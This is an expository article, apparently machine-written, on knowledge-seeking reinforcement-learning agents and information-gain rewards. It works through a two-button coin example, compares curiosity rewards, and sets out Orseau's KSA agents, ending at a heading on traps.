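# Knowledge-seeking agents and information-gain rewards that run out

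## Background: agents that keep beliefs about their world

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical agent whose only goal is to learn which environment it is in. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Usually somebody outside the agent sets that reward, such as points in a game. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that an agent trained this way is never fully autonomous, because a "teacher" must first decide what earns reward. He proposed an agent that needs no teacher and explores its world as well as it can. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) extended the proposal to worlds with randomness. Their agent seeks information gain, which is roughly how much an observation changes its beliefs.

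A reward of this kind may run out. If the world follows one fixed set of rules, an agent that has learned them has nothing left to learn, and its reward should fall towards zero. Whether this happens matters because exploring has drawbacks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) points out that an exploring agent gives up rewards it could have now and may enter a trap it cannot leave. If an agent has a task as well as a drive to learn, a drive that never weakens can keep the agent from doing the task. An agent whose only goal is to learn never gets a reason from that goal to stop exploring.

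Even an agent that works only for an outside reward can explore for too long, as a small experiment in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) shows. The agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid in which a single tile gave a reward, with probability 3/4. One version of the agent assumed from the start that exactly one tile gave rewards and only had to find out which. Another version treated every tile as a separate unknown, so finding the rewarding tile taught it nothing about the others. It went on exploring and collected less reward on average. Aslanides attributes the shortfall partly to this extra exploration and partly to the poorer knowledge with which that version began. The grid and the reward were the same for both versions, but their beliefs differed, and the theory of knowledge-seeking is largely about how such beliefs change.

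### The loop, and a world with two buttons

At each time step t, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation, which in ordinary reinforcement learning includes a reward. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that takes any history and returns a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a rule that takes a history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible observation. In Leike's example, the agent is a robot whose actions move its motors and send data over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors.

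An environment is deterministic if it always gives probability 1 to a single observation, and stochastic otherwise. One failed prediction is enough to discard a theory in a deterministic world, but in a stochastic world an unlikely observation counts against a theory without refuting it, so learning is slower and needs more mathematics.

In this model, the agent is separate from its world and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Leike grants that this is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false for real machines, which are part of the world they act on. The standard theory of knowledge-seeking agents nevertheless uses this model.

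A simple example is a world with two buttons. Each press tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. Button A tosses a coin that the agent knows is fair. Button B tosses a coin whose bias never changes, whatever the agent does. This coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely.

### Priors, posteriors and the mixture

The agent's beliefs are a list of probabilities, one for each hypothesis. A hypothesis ν is a candidate environment, and its probability, or weight, is w(ν). The weights are called the prior before the agent sees any data and the posterior afterward. The two-button world has two hypotheses, heads-heavy and tails-heavy, which agree about A and disagree about B.

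The proofs repeatedly use two conditions on the prior. The first is that every hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, since no later observation can raise a weight of exactly zero. (Aslanides records an informal name, "Bayes Hell", for the situation of an agent that has ruled out the truth in this way.) The second is realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Leike calls this a weak assumption so long as the class of hypotheses is very large, for example all environments that a computer could simulate. It is a much stronger assumption for a short list of hypotheses written by hand.

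To predict the next observation, the agent averages over its hypotheses. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which builds a working agent on this principle, contrasts it with committing to any single model. The average is the mixture, written ξ. For an observation e,

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses and ν(e) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to e. For the first press of B, the mixture's probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. For A it is also 0.5. If the agent looks only at its own predictions, the two buttons are indistinguishable.

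The difference appears once the agent learns from a result. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns the old weight of each hypothesis into a new one:

new w(ν) = w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e).

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If the first press of B lands heads, the weight of heads-heavy rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and the weight of tails-heavy drops to 0.1. The same arithmetic gives the following values for a few short runs.

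| Results from B so far | Weight of heads-heavy | Mixture's probability of heads on the next press of B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| heads, heads | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| heads, tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each heads from B multiplies the odds in favour of heads-heavy by nine, and each tails divides them by nine. Pressing A, even a thousand times, leaves the odds unchanged and teaches the agent nothing about B. A's result has a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses, and therefore under the mixture, so Bayes' rule multiplies every weight by 1.

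This holds beyond the button example. Leike shows that a Bayesian agent with the truth among its hypotheses eventually estimates correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. The result does not cover actions the agent doesn't take, because the agent gets no evidence about them. It therefore has to be given a reason to try actions such as pressing B.

### Entropy, KL divergence and two kinds of uncertainty

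Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over outcomes x it is

Ent(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Using base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5) = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 has an entropy of −(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero entropy. The formula also applies to the agent's beliefs. The weights on the two hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit before any press of B, which falls to 0.469 bits after a single heads.

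KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

If P is the heads-heavy coin and Q is a fair one, then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the distributions, so KL(Q‖P) is about 0.737 bits.

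The two buttons differ in the kind of uncertainty they involve. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) distinguishes the two kinds using the formula for the mixture, in which each term is the product of w(ν) and ν(e). The weight w(ν) reflects epistemic uncertainty, the agent's doubt about which hypothesis is true, which more data removes. The factor ν(e) reflects aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that remains even if ν is true, which no data removes.

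The first toss of either button carries 1 bit of entropy under the mixture. For A, all of it is aleatoric. For B, 0.469 bits are aleatoric, because an observer who already knew which coin was behind the button would still have that much uncertainty about the toss. The remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic, because they come from not knowing the coin. Further presses of B tend to reduce the epistemic part, but the aleatoric part does not change, so the agent never learns to predict every toss.

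The split depends on the agent's hypotheses as well as on the coins. If the agent thought A's coin might also be biased, part of its uncertainty about A would become epistemic, even though nothing in the world had changed.

### The universal prior and AIXI

Two hypotheses are enough for an agent with two buttons. The most ambitious choice for an agent that might find itself anywhere is to include every environment that a computer program could simulate. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, spreads probability over all of these environments. It gives environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Every environment therefore starts with a probability above zero, but those with shorter programs get more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's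 starts with about a thousandth of its probability.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, builds its mixture from this prior and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that mixture. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, to keep the infinite sum finite. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can compute K in general, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm. AIXI is still used as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

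AIXI explores only as far as it expects exploring to increase its reward. If every press of A gave a reward of 0.9, and B gave 1 for heads and 0 for tails, even the better of B's two possible coins would average only 0.9 per press. A reward-maximizing agent would therefore press A forever and never find out which coin B has. It would lose no reward by not knowing, but in richer worlds an agent can lose a great deal by avoiding a valuable action because of a prior belief it never tests. Aslanides restates a 2015 theorem of Leike and Hutter that shows how bad this can get. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which the agent never departs from that policy, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small threshold. The agent then never collects the evidence that would correct the prior, even though the prior rules nothing out.

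### Reward from outside and from within

AIXI maximizes extrinsic reward, which it receives for a task. An intrinsic reward is one that an agent computes from its own learning. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent's goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each history. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, that number is the reward that has just arrived. Replacing it with a measure of what the agent has just learned produces a knowledge-seeking agent, without changing the beliefs, the mixture or the planning method.

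A designer can also add the two kinds of reward together, so that the agent does its task and gets a bonus for learning. Such an agent must still choose at every step between using what it knows (exploitation) and finding out more (exploration). A pure knowledge-seeker does not face this trade-off, because exploring is its whole task. Aslanides gives this as one reason to study pure knowledge-seekers. Another is that they need no arbitrary reward signal, since he considers knowledge an objective quantity once someone has fixed the hypotheses and the prior.

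How much an agent expects to learn depends on its starting beliefs. An agent that starts out evenly divided on whether B's coin is heads-heavy or tails-heavy has 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. If it started out 99 per cent sure that the coin was heads-heavy, it would have only about 0.08 bits to remove and would expect to learn much less from pressing the same button, even if the coin were in fact tails-heavy.

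## What information gain rewards, and how it differs from surprise and novelty

Information gain is the KL divergence between the agent's weights before and after an observation. With w(ν|e) for the weight of hypothesis ν after observation e, it takes the form that Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, use:

IG(e) = Σ w(ν|e) log [w(ν|e) / w(ν)].

If the first press of button B comes up heads, the weights move from even to 0.9 and 0.1, a gain of 0.531 bits. Tails gives the same gain by symmetry. Pressing A never changes the weights, so its gain is always zero.

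The agent has to choose a button before it sees the result, so it needs a forecast of the gain. Statisticians had met this problem earlier, in choosing between experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built a measure on Claude Shannon's information theory for experiments whose purpose is knowledge about the world rather than a decision. Applied to an agent's action a, it is the expected information gain,

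EIG(a) = Σ ξ(e) · IG(e),

where the sum runs over the observations that may follow a, and ξ is the mixture.

This average uses the agent's own probabilities. An agent can also wait and compute the gain from what actually happened. The two results can differ greatly if the agent's beliefs are badly wrong. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, warn that the literature is misleading about the difference between them. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) computes the expected gain for an agent that keeps its world model in a table, and the gain after the fact for an agent with a neural world model.

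### Several forms of one quantity

Bayes' rule supplies two substitutions: ξ(e) · w(ν|e) equals w(ν) · ν(e), and w(ν|e) / w(ν) equals ν(e) / ξ(e). Together they turn a sum about changing beliefs into a sum about predictions:

EIG = Σ ξ(e) Σ w(ν|e) log [w(ν|e) / w(ν)]

= Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

= Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ).

The weights in the last line are the agent's weights just before the observation. An action is informative to the extent that the hypotheses' predictions of what will follow it differ from their average prediction, the mixture. Aslanides and colleagues explain that the KL-KSA, the knowledge-seeking agent that maximizes expected information gain, is named after this form. On B's first press, each hypothesis lies 0.531 bits from the mixture, so the weighted average of these distances is also 0.531 bits. On any press of A, both hypotheses make the same prediction as the mixture,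 so the average is zero.

Splitting the logarithm gives another form:

EIG = Ent(ξ) − Σ w(ν) · Ent(ν).

Here Ent(ξ) is the agent's whole uncertainty about the next observation, and the sum subtracts the aleatoric part. Information theorists call the result the mutual information between the observation and the hypothesis. It is the amount by which learning either of them would reduce uncertainty about the other, on average. Because it is symmetric, it can equally well measure the agent's doubt about the hypotheses:

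EIG = Ent(w) − Σ ξ(e) · Ent(w(·|e)).

Expected information gain is the entropy of the current beliefs minus their average entropy after the observation, which is how Lindley originally defined it. This agrees with the KL version because the new weights average back to the old ones: Σ ξ(e) · w(ν|e) = w(ν). So even when an agent expects its beliefs to move, it can't expect them to move towards any particular hypothesis.

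B's second press is a useful check on the two ways of calculating expected information gain, because their terms differ there. After one heads, the mixture's prediction for the next toss has an entropy of 0.680 bits, of which 0.469 are noise, leaving a gain of 0.211 bits. The agent's uncertainty about the coin is 0.469 bits and will average 0.258 bits after the toss, which is also a gain of 0.211 bits.

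The expected gain from the third press depends on the results of the first two. If they matched, which has a probability of 0.82, it is only 0.03 bits. If they differed, the agent is back at even weights and the expected gain is 0.531 bits again. Before the first press, the average over both cases is 0.12 bits. B's first three presses therefore have expected gains of about 0.53, 0.21 and 0.12 bits, a total of 0.86 of the one bit there is to learn.

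### The same presses under other rewards

Researchers have proposed many other rewards for curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) traces a progression from rewarding prediction error, to rewarding the rate at which that error falls, to rewarding expected information gain. The example of the two buttons shows how much the choice of reward matters.

The table below gives the average reward for each press, calculated before the agent has pressed anything. Surprisal is −log ξ(e), which is large for an observation to which the mixture gave a low probability. Its average under the agent's beliefs is the predictive entropy, Ent(ξ). Prediction error here is the squared difference between the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the mixture's probability of heads. The visit-count bonus is 1/N, where N counts the presses of that button, including the current one. Learning progress measures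 how much updating improves the agent's prediction of the toss it has just seen. It is the log of the agent's probability for that toss after updating, minus the log of its probability before.

| Reward | A, every press | B, press 1 | B, press 2 | B, press 3 | B, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Surprisal, or predictive entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
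| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Visit-count bonus | same as B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes surprisal does best by pressing A forever, because no press of either button has an expected surprisal above 1 bit and only A's stays at that level. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that, for an exactly Bayesian predictor, expected surprisal equals expected information gain plus the entropy of the noise. So subtracting 0.47 bits from B's surprisal row gives B's information gain, and subtracting 1 bit from A's row gives A's. Aubret and colleagues derive prediction error from information gain about the true dynamics by assuming that the world is deterministic, which removes the noise term. Surprisal is a good measure of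 learning under that assumption, but when the world is not deterministic, the agent can get stuck on a source of endless randomness, the "noisy TV" of later debates.

Surprisal and information gain can also differ for a single observation. Suppose each of B's two possible coins had one chance in a thousand of landing on its edge. An edge landing would carry about 10 bits of surprisal but no information gain, because it would be equally improbable under both hypotheses. Itti and Baldi made this argument against treating every outlier as surprising in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005). They called the KL divergence from prior to posterior "Bayesian surprise" and named its unit the "wow". They recorded where eight people looked while watching video clips. They found that 72 per cent of gaze shifts went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise, and that the measure predicted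 gaze nearly 20 per cent better than the best of five rival measures. Their model used only simple image features such as colour and motion, so the experiment is evidence about human attention and doesn't test whether the reward makes an agent explore well.

A bonus based on visit counts fades as it should, but it fades equally for both buttons, so an agent that follows it spends half its presses on A. Counts are a fair substitute for information gain if the agent knows equally little about every action. Sun and colleagues show that when an agent learns the probabilities of a fixed set of outcomes from scratch (with a standard prior, the Dirichlet), the expected gain from another trial shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trials so far. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) cites a 2016 result by Bellemare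 and colleagues in which visit counts are interpreted as the information gain of an agent that models how often observations occur. Counts are a poor substitute here because the agent already knows button A's odds.

A novelty reward also depends on what the agent counts. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists novelty, along with prediction error, among the rewards that stay high when an agent observes pure noise. This is true if the agent counts visits to states and every screen of noise registers as a new state, but not if it counts its presses of a button. *From Curiosity to Competence* defines novelty by how rarely the agent has visited a state. In its experiments, information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty for both kinds of agent.

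Learning progress comes closest to information gain. It is zero for A and fades for B. Its figures are higher than those for information gain because the agent judges the toss with beliefs it has already updated on that toss. For an exact Bayesian, average learning progress is never below the expected information gain. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) extends the idea by adding up the improvement over all the transitions the agent has visited so far, and this sum also has an expected value of zero on pure noise. An advantage of learning progress in practice is that it needs only a predictive model, whereas information gain needs an explicit set of hypotheses with a probability for each.

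### Gains that leave the agent less sure, or wrong

If B lands heads and then tails, the second toss returns the weights to even. This makes the agent less sure, raising the entropy of its beliefs from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. The KL gain from the second toss is still positive, at 0.737 bits, and is larger than the gain from the first.

| Second toss, after a first heads | Mixture's probability | KL gain (bits) | Drop in entropy (bits) |
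|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.82 | 0.096 | 0.374 |
| tails | 0.18 | 0.737 | −0.531 |
| average | | 0.211 | 0.211 |

The two columns have the same average but differ on individual tosses. The KL version gives the largest reward for the toss that overturns the agent's opinion, while the entropy version rewards the toss that confirms it and gives a negative reward for the other. Researchers on knowledge-seeking use both versions. Aslanides and colleagues define the reward of the KL-KSA as the drop in entropy, so a single step can bring a negative reward. An agent that plans by exact averages under its own beliefs behaves the same either way, but the choice matters for an agent that learns from the rewards it receives.

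Lindley knew that a surprising result could leave an experimenter less certain. He also proved that the average gain is never negative, and that "any experiment is informative, on the average" as long as the probabilities of its results depend on the unknown quantity. Gureckis (2021), in *A Note About Negative Information*, stresses that this theorem applies only to the average the experimenter expects, given the prior. If the prior matches the world poorly, the real average can be negative.

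Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that button B's coin is heads-heavy, when it is in fact tails-heavy. The agent expects a press to lower the entropy of its beliefs by about 0.025 bits. But nine tosses in ten land tails, so a press raises the entropy by 0.29 bits on average. The agent's beliefs are still improving, because each tails moves them towards the truth, but entropy measures only how confident they are and not how accurate.

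The KL gain has a corresponding weakness, because it is positive for any change of mind, including a change for the worse. If B's coin is tails-heavy, its first toss still has one chance in ten of landing heads. If it does, the agent puts a weight of 0.9 on the false hypothesis and receives 0.531 bits, the same as it would have received for moving towards the truth. *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain* (Enßlin, 2025) calls this quantity the apparent information gain. In the paper's example, Alice knows that a coin shows heads but leads Bob to believe it shows tails. Bob's apparent gain is one bit, although his knowledge has got worse.

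Enßlin proposes a corrected measure called achieved information gain. It is the divergence of the ideal belief from the old belief, minus the divergence of the ideal belief from the new belief. If the ideal is certainty about the true hypothesis μ, this measure equals log [w(μ|e) / w(μ)], the change in the log of the weight on the truth. The misleading heads then scores log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits, and a tails scores log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. An agent can't use this measure as its reward, because computing it requires knowing the truth.

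Under the corrected measure, the achieved gain from the first press, averaged over the true coin's tosses, is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits. In general, this average is KL(μ‖ξ), the divergence of the true hypothesis's predictions from the mixture's. It is never negative if the truth is among the hypotheses, however little weight it has. Individual observations can mislead such an agent, but on average they move it towards the truth.

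Averaging under the agent's own beliefs therefore makes the KL and entropy versions agree, and it guarantees that no action has a negative expected gain. But it doesn't correct those beliefs. The overconfident agent expects to gain 0.025 bits from pressing B, but its actual KL gain would average about 0.14 bits, so it might choose a less informative button instead. If B's coin were actually fair, neither hypothesis would be true. The odds would wander at random, and the agent would become almost certain of heads-heavy at some times and of tails-heavy at others, receiving positive gains on every swing.

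### Adding up gains and planning ahead

Lindley's experimenter picks one experiment at a time, and most of the early statistical work assumed that a measurement leaves the world unchanged. An agent's actions, however, change its situation and therefore what it can learn next. *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) made information gain the reward of a reinforcement learner. The agent estimated the probability of each transition from its observed frequency rather than by Bayesian updating. Its reward was the change in those estimates after each action, measured in three ways, one of them a KL divergence.

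Storck and colleagues tried their method in a small world of ten states with ten actions each, in which only the tenth state had random outcomes. In the other states, one trial of an action was enough to learn its result, but the probabilities in the tenth state took many trials to estimate. The agent had to discover this difference, and at first it did worse than an agent that acted at random. After 1,024 actions, the total error of its estimates (again a sum of KL divergences) was about 68, against 3 for the random agent. After 262,144 actions, its error was 0.35, against 1.07 for the random agent. They compared their method only with random exploration and left comparisons with stronger methods to future work.

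Their agent learned by trial and error which actions earned reward. Sun and colleagues worked out what an agent should do if it could plan exactly with Bayesian beliefs. Their starting point is that the expected gain from two presses, measured from the original prior, equals the expected gain from the first press plus the expected gain from the second. If w, w′ and w″ are the weights at the start, after one press and after two, then log(w″/w) = log(w″/w′) + log(w′/w). The first term gives the gain from the second press. The second term gives the gain from the first, because w″ averages back to w′ over the second toss. For B the sum is 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits.

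The gains an agent actually receives don't add up in this way. Heads followed by tails brings 0.531 and then 0.737 bits, a total of 1.268, but the agent's beliefs end where they started, so its gain relative to the prior is zero. Sun and colleagues plotted the same effect for 1,000 draws from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the one-step gains rose throughout, while the gain relative to the prior rose and fell, and the gap between them grew large. An agent's total reward is therefore a poor measure of how much it knows.

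Because expected gains add up, an agent can plan for them much as it would for other rewards. With τ steps left, the best expected total from taking action a is the expected gain of a plus the best expected total from the situation that follows, with τ − 1 steps left. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent that plans this way, working backwards from the last step, gets the largest possible expected gain over its lifetime. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) write the corresponding quantity as a single term, the mutual information between a whole sequence of future observations and the unknown parameters of the environment.

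Planning matters when the way to an informative place is uninformative. Suppose button B is in the next room, behind a door the agent already understands. A third button, C, is in the agent's own room, and its coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4. Pressing C has an expected gain of only 0.03 bits, but walking through the door has none. A greedy agent, which looks one step ahead, presses C forever, because C's expected gain shrinks but never reaches zero. An agent that looks two steps ahead expects about 0.06 bits from pressing C twice and 0.53 bits from walking to B and pressing it, so it goes through the door.

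Exact planning takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. Sun and colleagues therefore tested an approximation that plans as if the agent's beliefs would stay fixed, then replans after each observation. They prove that in a finite world where every state can be reached from every other, the approximation becomes as good as exact planning in the long run. Their test world had two clusters of five states with random transitions, joined by a corridor of 50 states in which every move had only one possible result. Over a typical run of 4,000 steps, the planning agent and a greedy one both travelled back and forth between the clusters, but the planner learned faster, especially early on. A third agent used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method of the 1995 experiments, with the information gain it actually received as its reward. It never left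 the first cluster, because after a few tries it had nothing more to learn from the moves into the corridor, and their learned value fell below that of staying put.

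## Universal knowledge-seeking agents

Sun and colleagues tested their planner in a finite world whose states it could list in advance. Laurent Orseau's agents begin with far more hypotheses, one for each environment covered by the universal prior. A theorem about such an agent only has to assume that some program could simulate the world, and doesn't require a list of states.

### Making the history improbable

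Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a short definition of Orseau's 2011 agent, which is meant for deterministic worlds. Each hypothesis is a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations, and the prior gives it a weight ρ(q). A program is consistent with a history h if, given the actions in h, it outputs exactly the observations in h. The total weight of all consistent programs is ρ(h), and the agent's utility is

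u(h) = −ρ(h).

ρ(h) is the probability the agent initially assigned to these observations given these actions. It is also the total weight of the hypotheses that have survived so far, because each hypothesis is a deterministic program that either reproduces the history or is refuted by it. An agent that makes its history as improbable as possible therefore rules out the most hypotheses by weight.

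Suppose a lamp has eight possible wirings, all equally likely. Switch P lights the lamp only under the first wiring, and switch Q lights it under the first four. Flipping Q leaves half the weight whatever happens. Flipping P leaves one eighth of the weight if the lamp lights and seven eighths if it doesn't. The first result has a probability of 1/8 and the second 7/8, so the expected surviving weight is 1/64 + 49/64 ≈ 0.78. The agent flips Q. In general, an action a after history h has an expected surviving weight of

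ρ(h) · Σ ρ(o|ha)²,

where the sum runs over the possible observations o. This is smallest when the agent's prediction is spread evenly over many observations.

The total weight of the programs still consistent with the agent's observations can't fall below the weight of the true program. This limits the total reward the agent can collect. Under the universal prior, the true program's weight is 2^(−K), so Ring and Orseau describe the agent as trying to maximize the Kolmogorov complexity K of what it knows about its environment.

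Later work splits the utility into a reward for each observation. Aslanides lists two such variants, named after the form of their expected rewards, and credits them to Orseau. The table includes KL-KSA for comparison.

| Agent | Reward for observation e | Expected reward | Switch P | Switch Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-KSA | −ξ(e) | −Σ ξ(e)² | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| Shannon-KSA | −log ξ(e) | Ent(ξ) | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |
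| KL-KSA | Ent(w) − Ent(w after e) | Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ) | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |

Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA agree here because every wiring is deterministic, so all of the agent's uncertainty about the lamp is uncertainty about the wiring. Square-KSA ranks the two switches the same way, but it doesn't always agree with the other two. Take an action with 26 possible results, one with a probability of 0.75 and the others with 0.01 each. Square-KSA values it at −0.565 and ranks it below flipping Q, while Shannon-KSA values it at 1.97 bits, almost twice as much as flipping Q. Shannon-KSA's logarithmic reward has no upper limit, so very rare observations can earn very large rewards, whereas Square-KSA's reward always lies between −1 and 0.

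### One distant step, and what the agent can put off

The agent plans by working backwards from the future, as an exact planner for information gain does, but it also weights the utility of each step. The horizon function w(t, k) sets how much utility at step k counts when the agent decides at step t. Ring and Orseau give their knowledge-seeker an unusual horizon function that equals 1 at a single step, k = t + m for a constant m, and 0 everywhere else.

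Such an agent judges a plan only by how much it will have ruled out m steps from now. It loses nothing by crossing an uninformative corridor if the corridor leads somewhere informative within those m steps, but it also has no reason to hurry. Suppose one press of a button would reveal the last thing left to learn in a small world. Pressing now and pressing at the next step leave the same surviving weight after m steps, so the two plans tie. Ring and Orseau break ties by a fixed ordering of the actions. If "wait" comes before "press", the agent waits. At the next step it again looks m steps ahead, so the tie recurs and the agent waits forever. Discounting would remove the tie by making an early gain count for more than a late one.

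Orseau's main theorem about the 2011 agent is that it is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them, the gap between its value and that of the best possible policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. A weaker version requires only that the gap, averaged over the agent's life so far, shrinks to zero. Value here means the agent's own utility, so the theorem is about how well the agent seeks knowledge. The button example shows why the proof could not cover every combination of horizon and tie-breaking rule.

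AIXI lacks the corresponding property for reward because it can stop exploring too soon. Aslanides restates Orseau's 2010 result that there is always some environment where AIXI's value eventually stays a fixed amount below the best possible.

Later sources differ on how far the optimality result extends. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state it for both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent, in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Aslanides states it for KL-KSA in "general environments" and cites Orseau's 2014 journal version. The narrower statement is safer to rely on. Aslanides also warns against reading too much into asymptotic optimality of any kind. Once an agent falls into a trap it can't leave, no policy does better than any other, so every policy counts as optimal from then on.

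### KL-KSA, for worlds with randomness

In a stochastic world the two meanings of ρ(h) come apart. A long run of coin tosses makes the history extremely improbable without ruling anything out. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that the 2011 agent might take noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. KL-KSA instead values a policy π by

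V(π) = Σ w(ν|h) · KL(ν^π‖ξ^π).

Here w(ν|h) is the current weight of hypothesis ν. The terms ν^π and ξ^π are the probabilities that the hypothesis and the mixture assign to sequences of future observations, from now until the end of the agent's planning period, if it follows π. The formula is the expected information gain from the previous examples, applied to a sequence instead of a single observation. It gives 0.742 bits for the policy of pressing button B twice and zero for any number of presses of A, which is why noise does not attract this agent.

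Orseau and colleagues define KL-KSA for any countable list of stochastic environments and any prior over the list. They focus mainly on the list of all computable stochastic environments with a universal prior. In Leike and Hutter's version, the agent counts the information it will receive up to a finite lifetime m, which may change over time. The value is finite because the lifetime is finite and each step has finitely many possible observations. In Aslanides's version, the agent plans over an unlimited future and discounts later gains. All these versions assume the true environment is on the list.

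Biehl and colleagues group KL-KSA with the 1995 agent of Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber because both maximize information gain about the environment. The 2013 paper adds a very large class of environments and proofs about the agent's behaviour in that class.

Shortly before that paper appeared, Orseau told Muehlhauser that KL-KSA would probably behave better than its predecessor even in deterministic worlds. He expected it to leave a source of information from time to time, explore elsewhere and come back, so it would not be a "monomaniac". In a deterministic world, KL-KSA and Shannon-KSA expect the same reward from any given plan over any given period. Any improvement would therefore have to come from a different horizon or from dropping the utility −ρ(h).

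### Predicting the results of actions it does not take

A Bayesian agent can stay wrong about actions it never takes. Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of those actions too. Leike and Hutter cite this as an advantage of the information-seeking agent in particular.

A short calculation shows why such a result is plausible. The value V(π) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them belongs to the true environment μ. That term can't exceed the whole sum, and the sum can't exceed V*, the value of the best policy. So for every policy π, whether or not the agent ever follows it,

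KL(μ^π‖ξ^π) ≤ V* / w(μ|h).

The left side measures the error in the agent's predictions about what would happen under π. If V* shrinks to zero and the weight of the truth does not, this error must vanish for all policies at once. Informally, if the hypotheses still disagreed about an untried action, trying it would provide information, so the agent would try it. V* does shrink to zero because the amount there is to learn is limited. The weight of the truth stays above some positive level with probability 1, though that level may be very low.

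The inequality also shows that a low V* at any given moment proves little about the accuracy of the agent's predictions. The overconfident agent is 99 per cent sure that button B's coin is heads-heavy when it is tails-heavy, so it expects a press to bring only 0.025 bits. It gives the truth a weight of 0.01, so the inequality allows an error of up to 2.5 bits, and the actual error is 2.44. If B were the only thing left to investigate, the agent would seem to have almost finished learning while its predictions were almost as bad as the inequality permits. It corrects its belief only if it keeps pressing B. The theorem guarantees correct predictions in the limit, but convergence may take a long time.

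An agent can also predict correctly without knowing which environment is the true one. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can separate it from the ordinary hypothesis, and the change can always be set at a later date. In a large enough class of environments, some false hypotheses therefore keep a positive weight forever. The agent can still learn to predict everything within its planning period, because these hypotheses either agree with the truth over that period or have very little weight.

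### Traps

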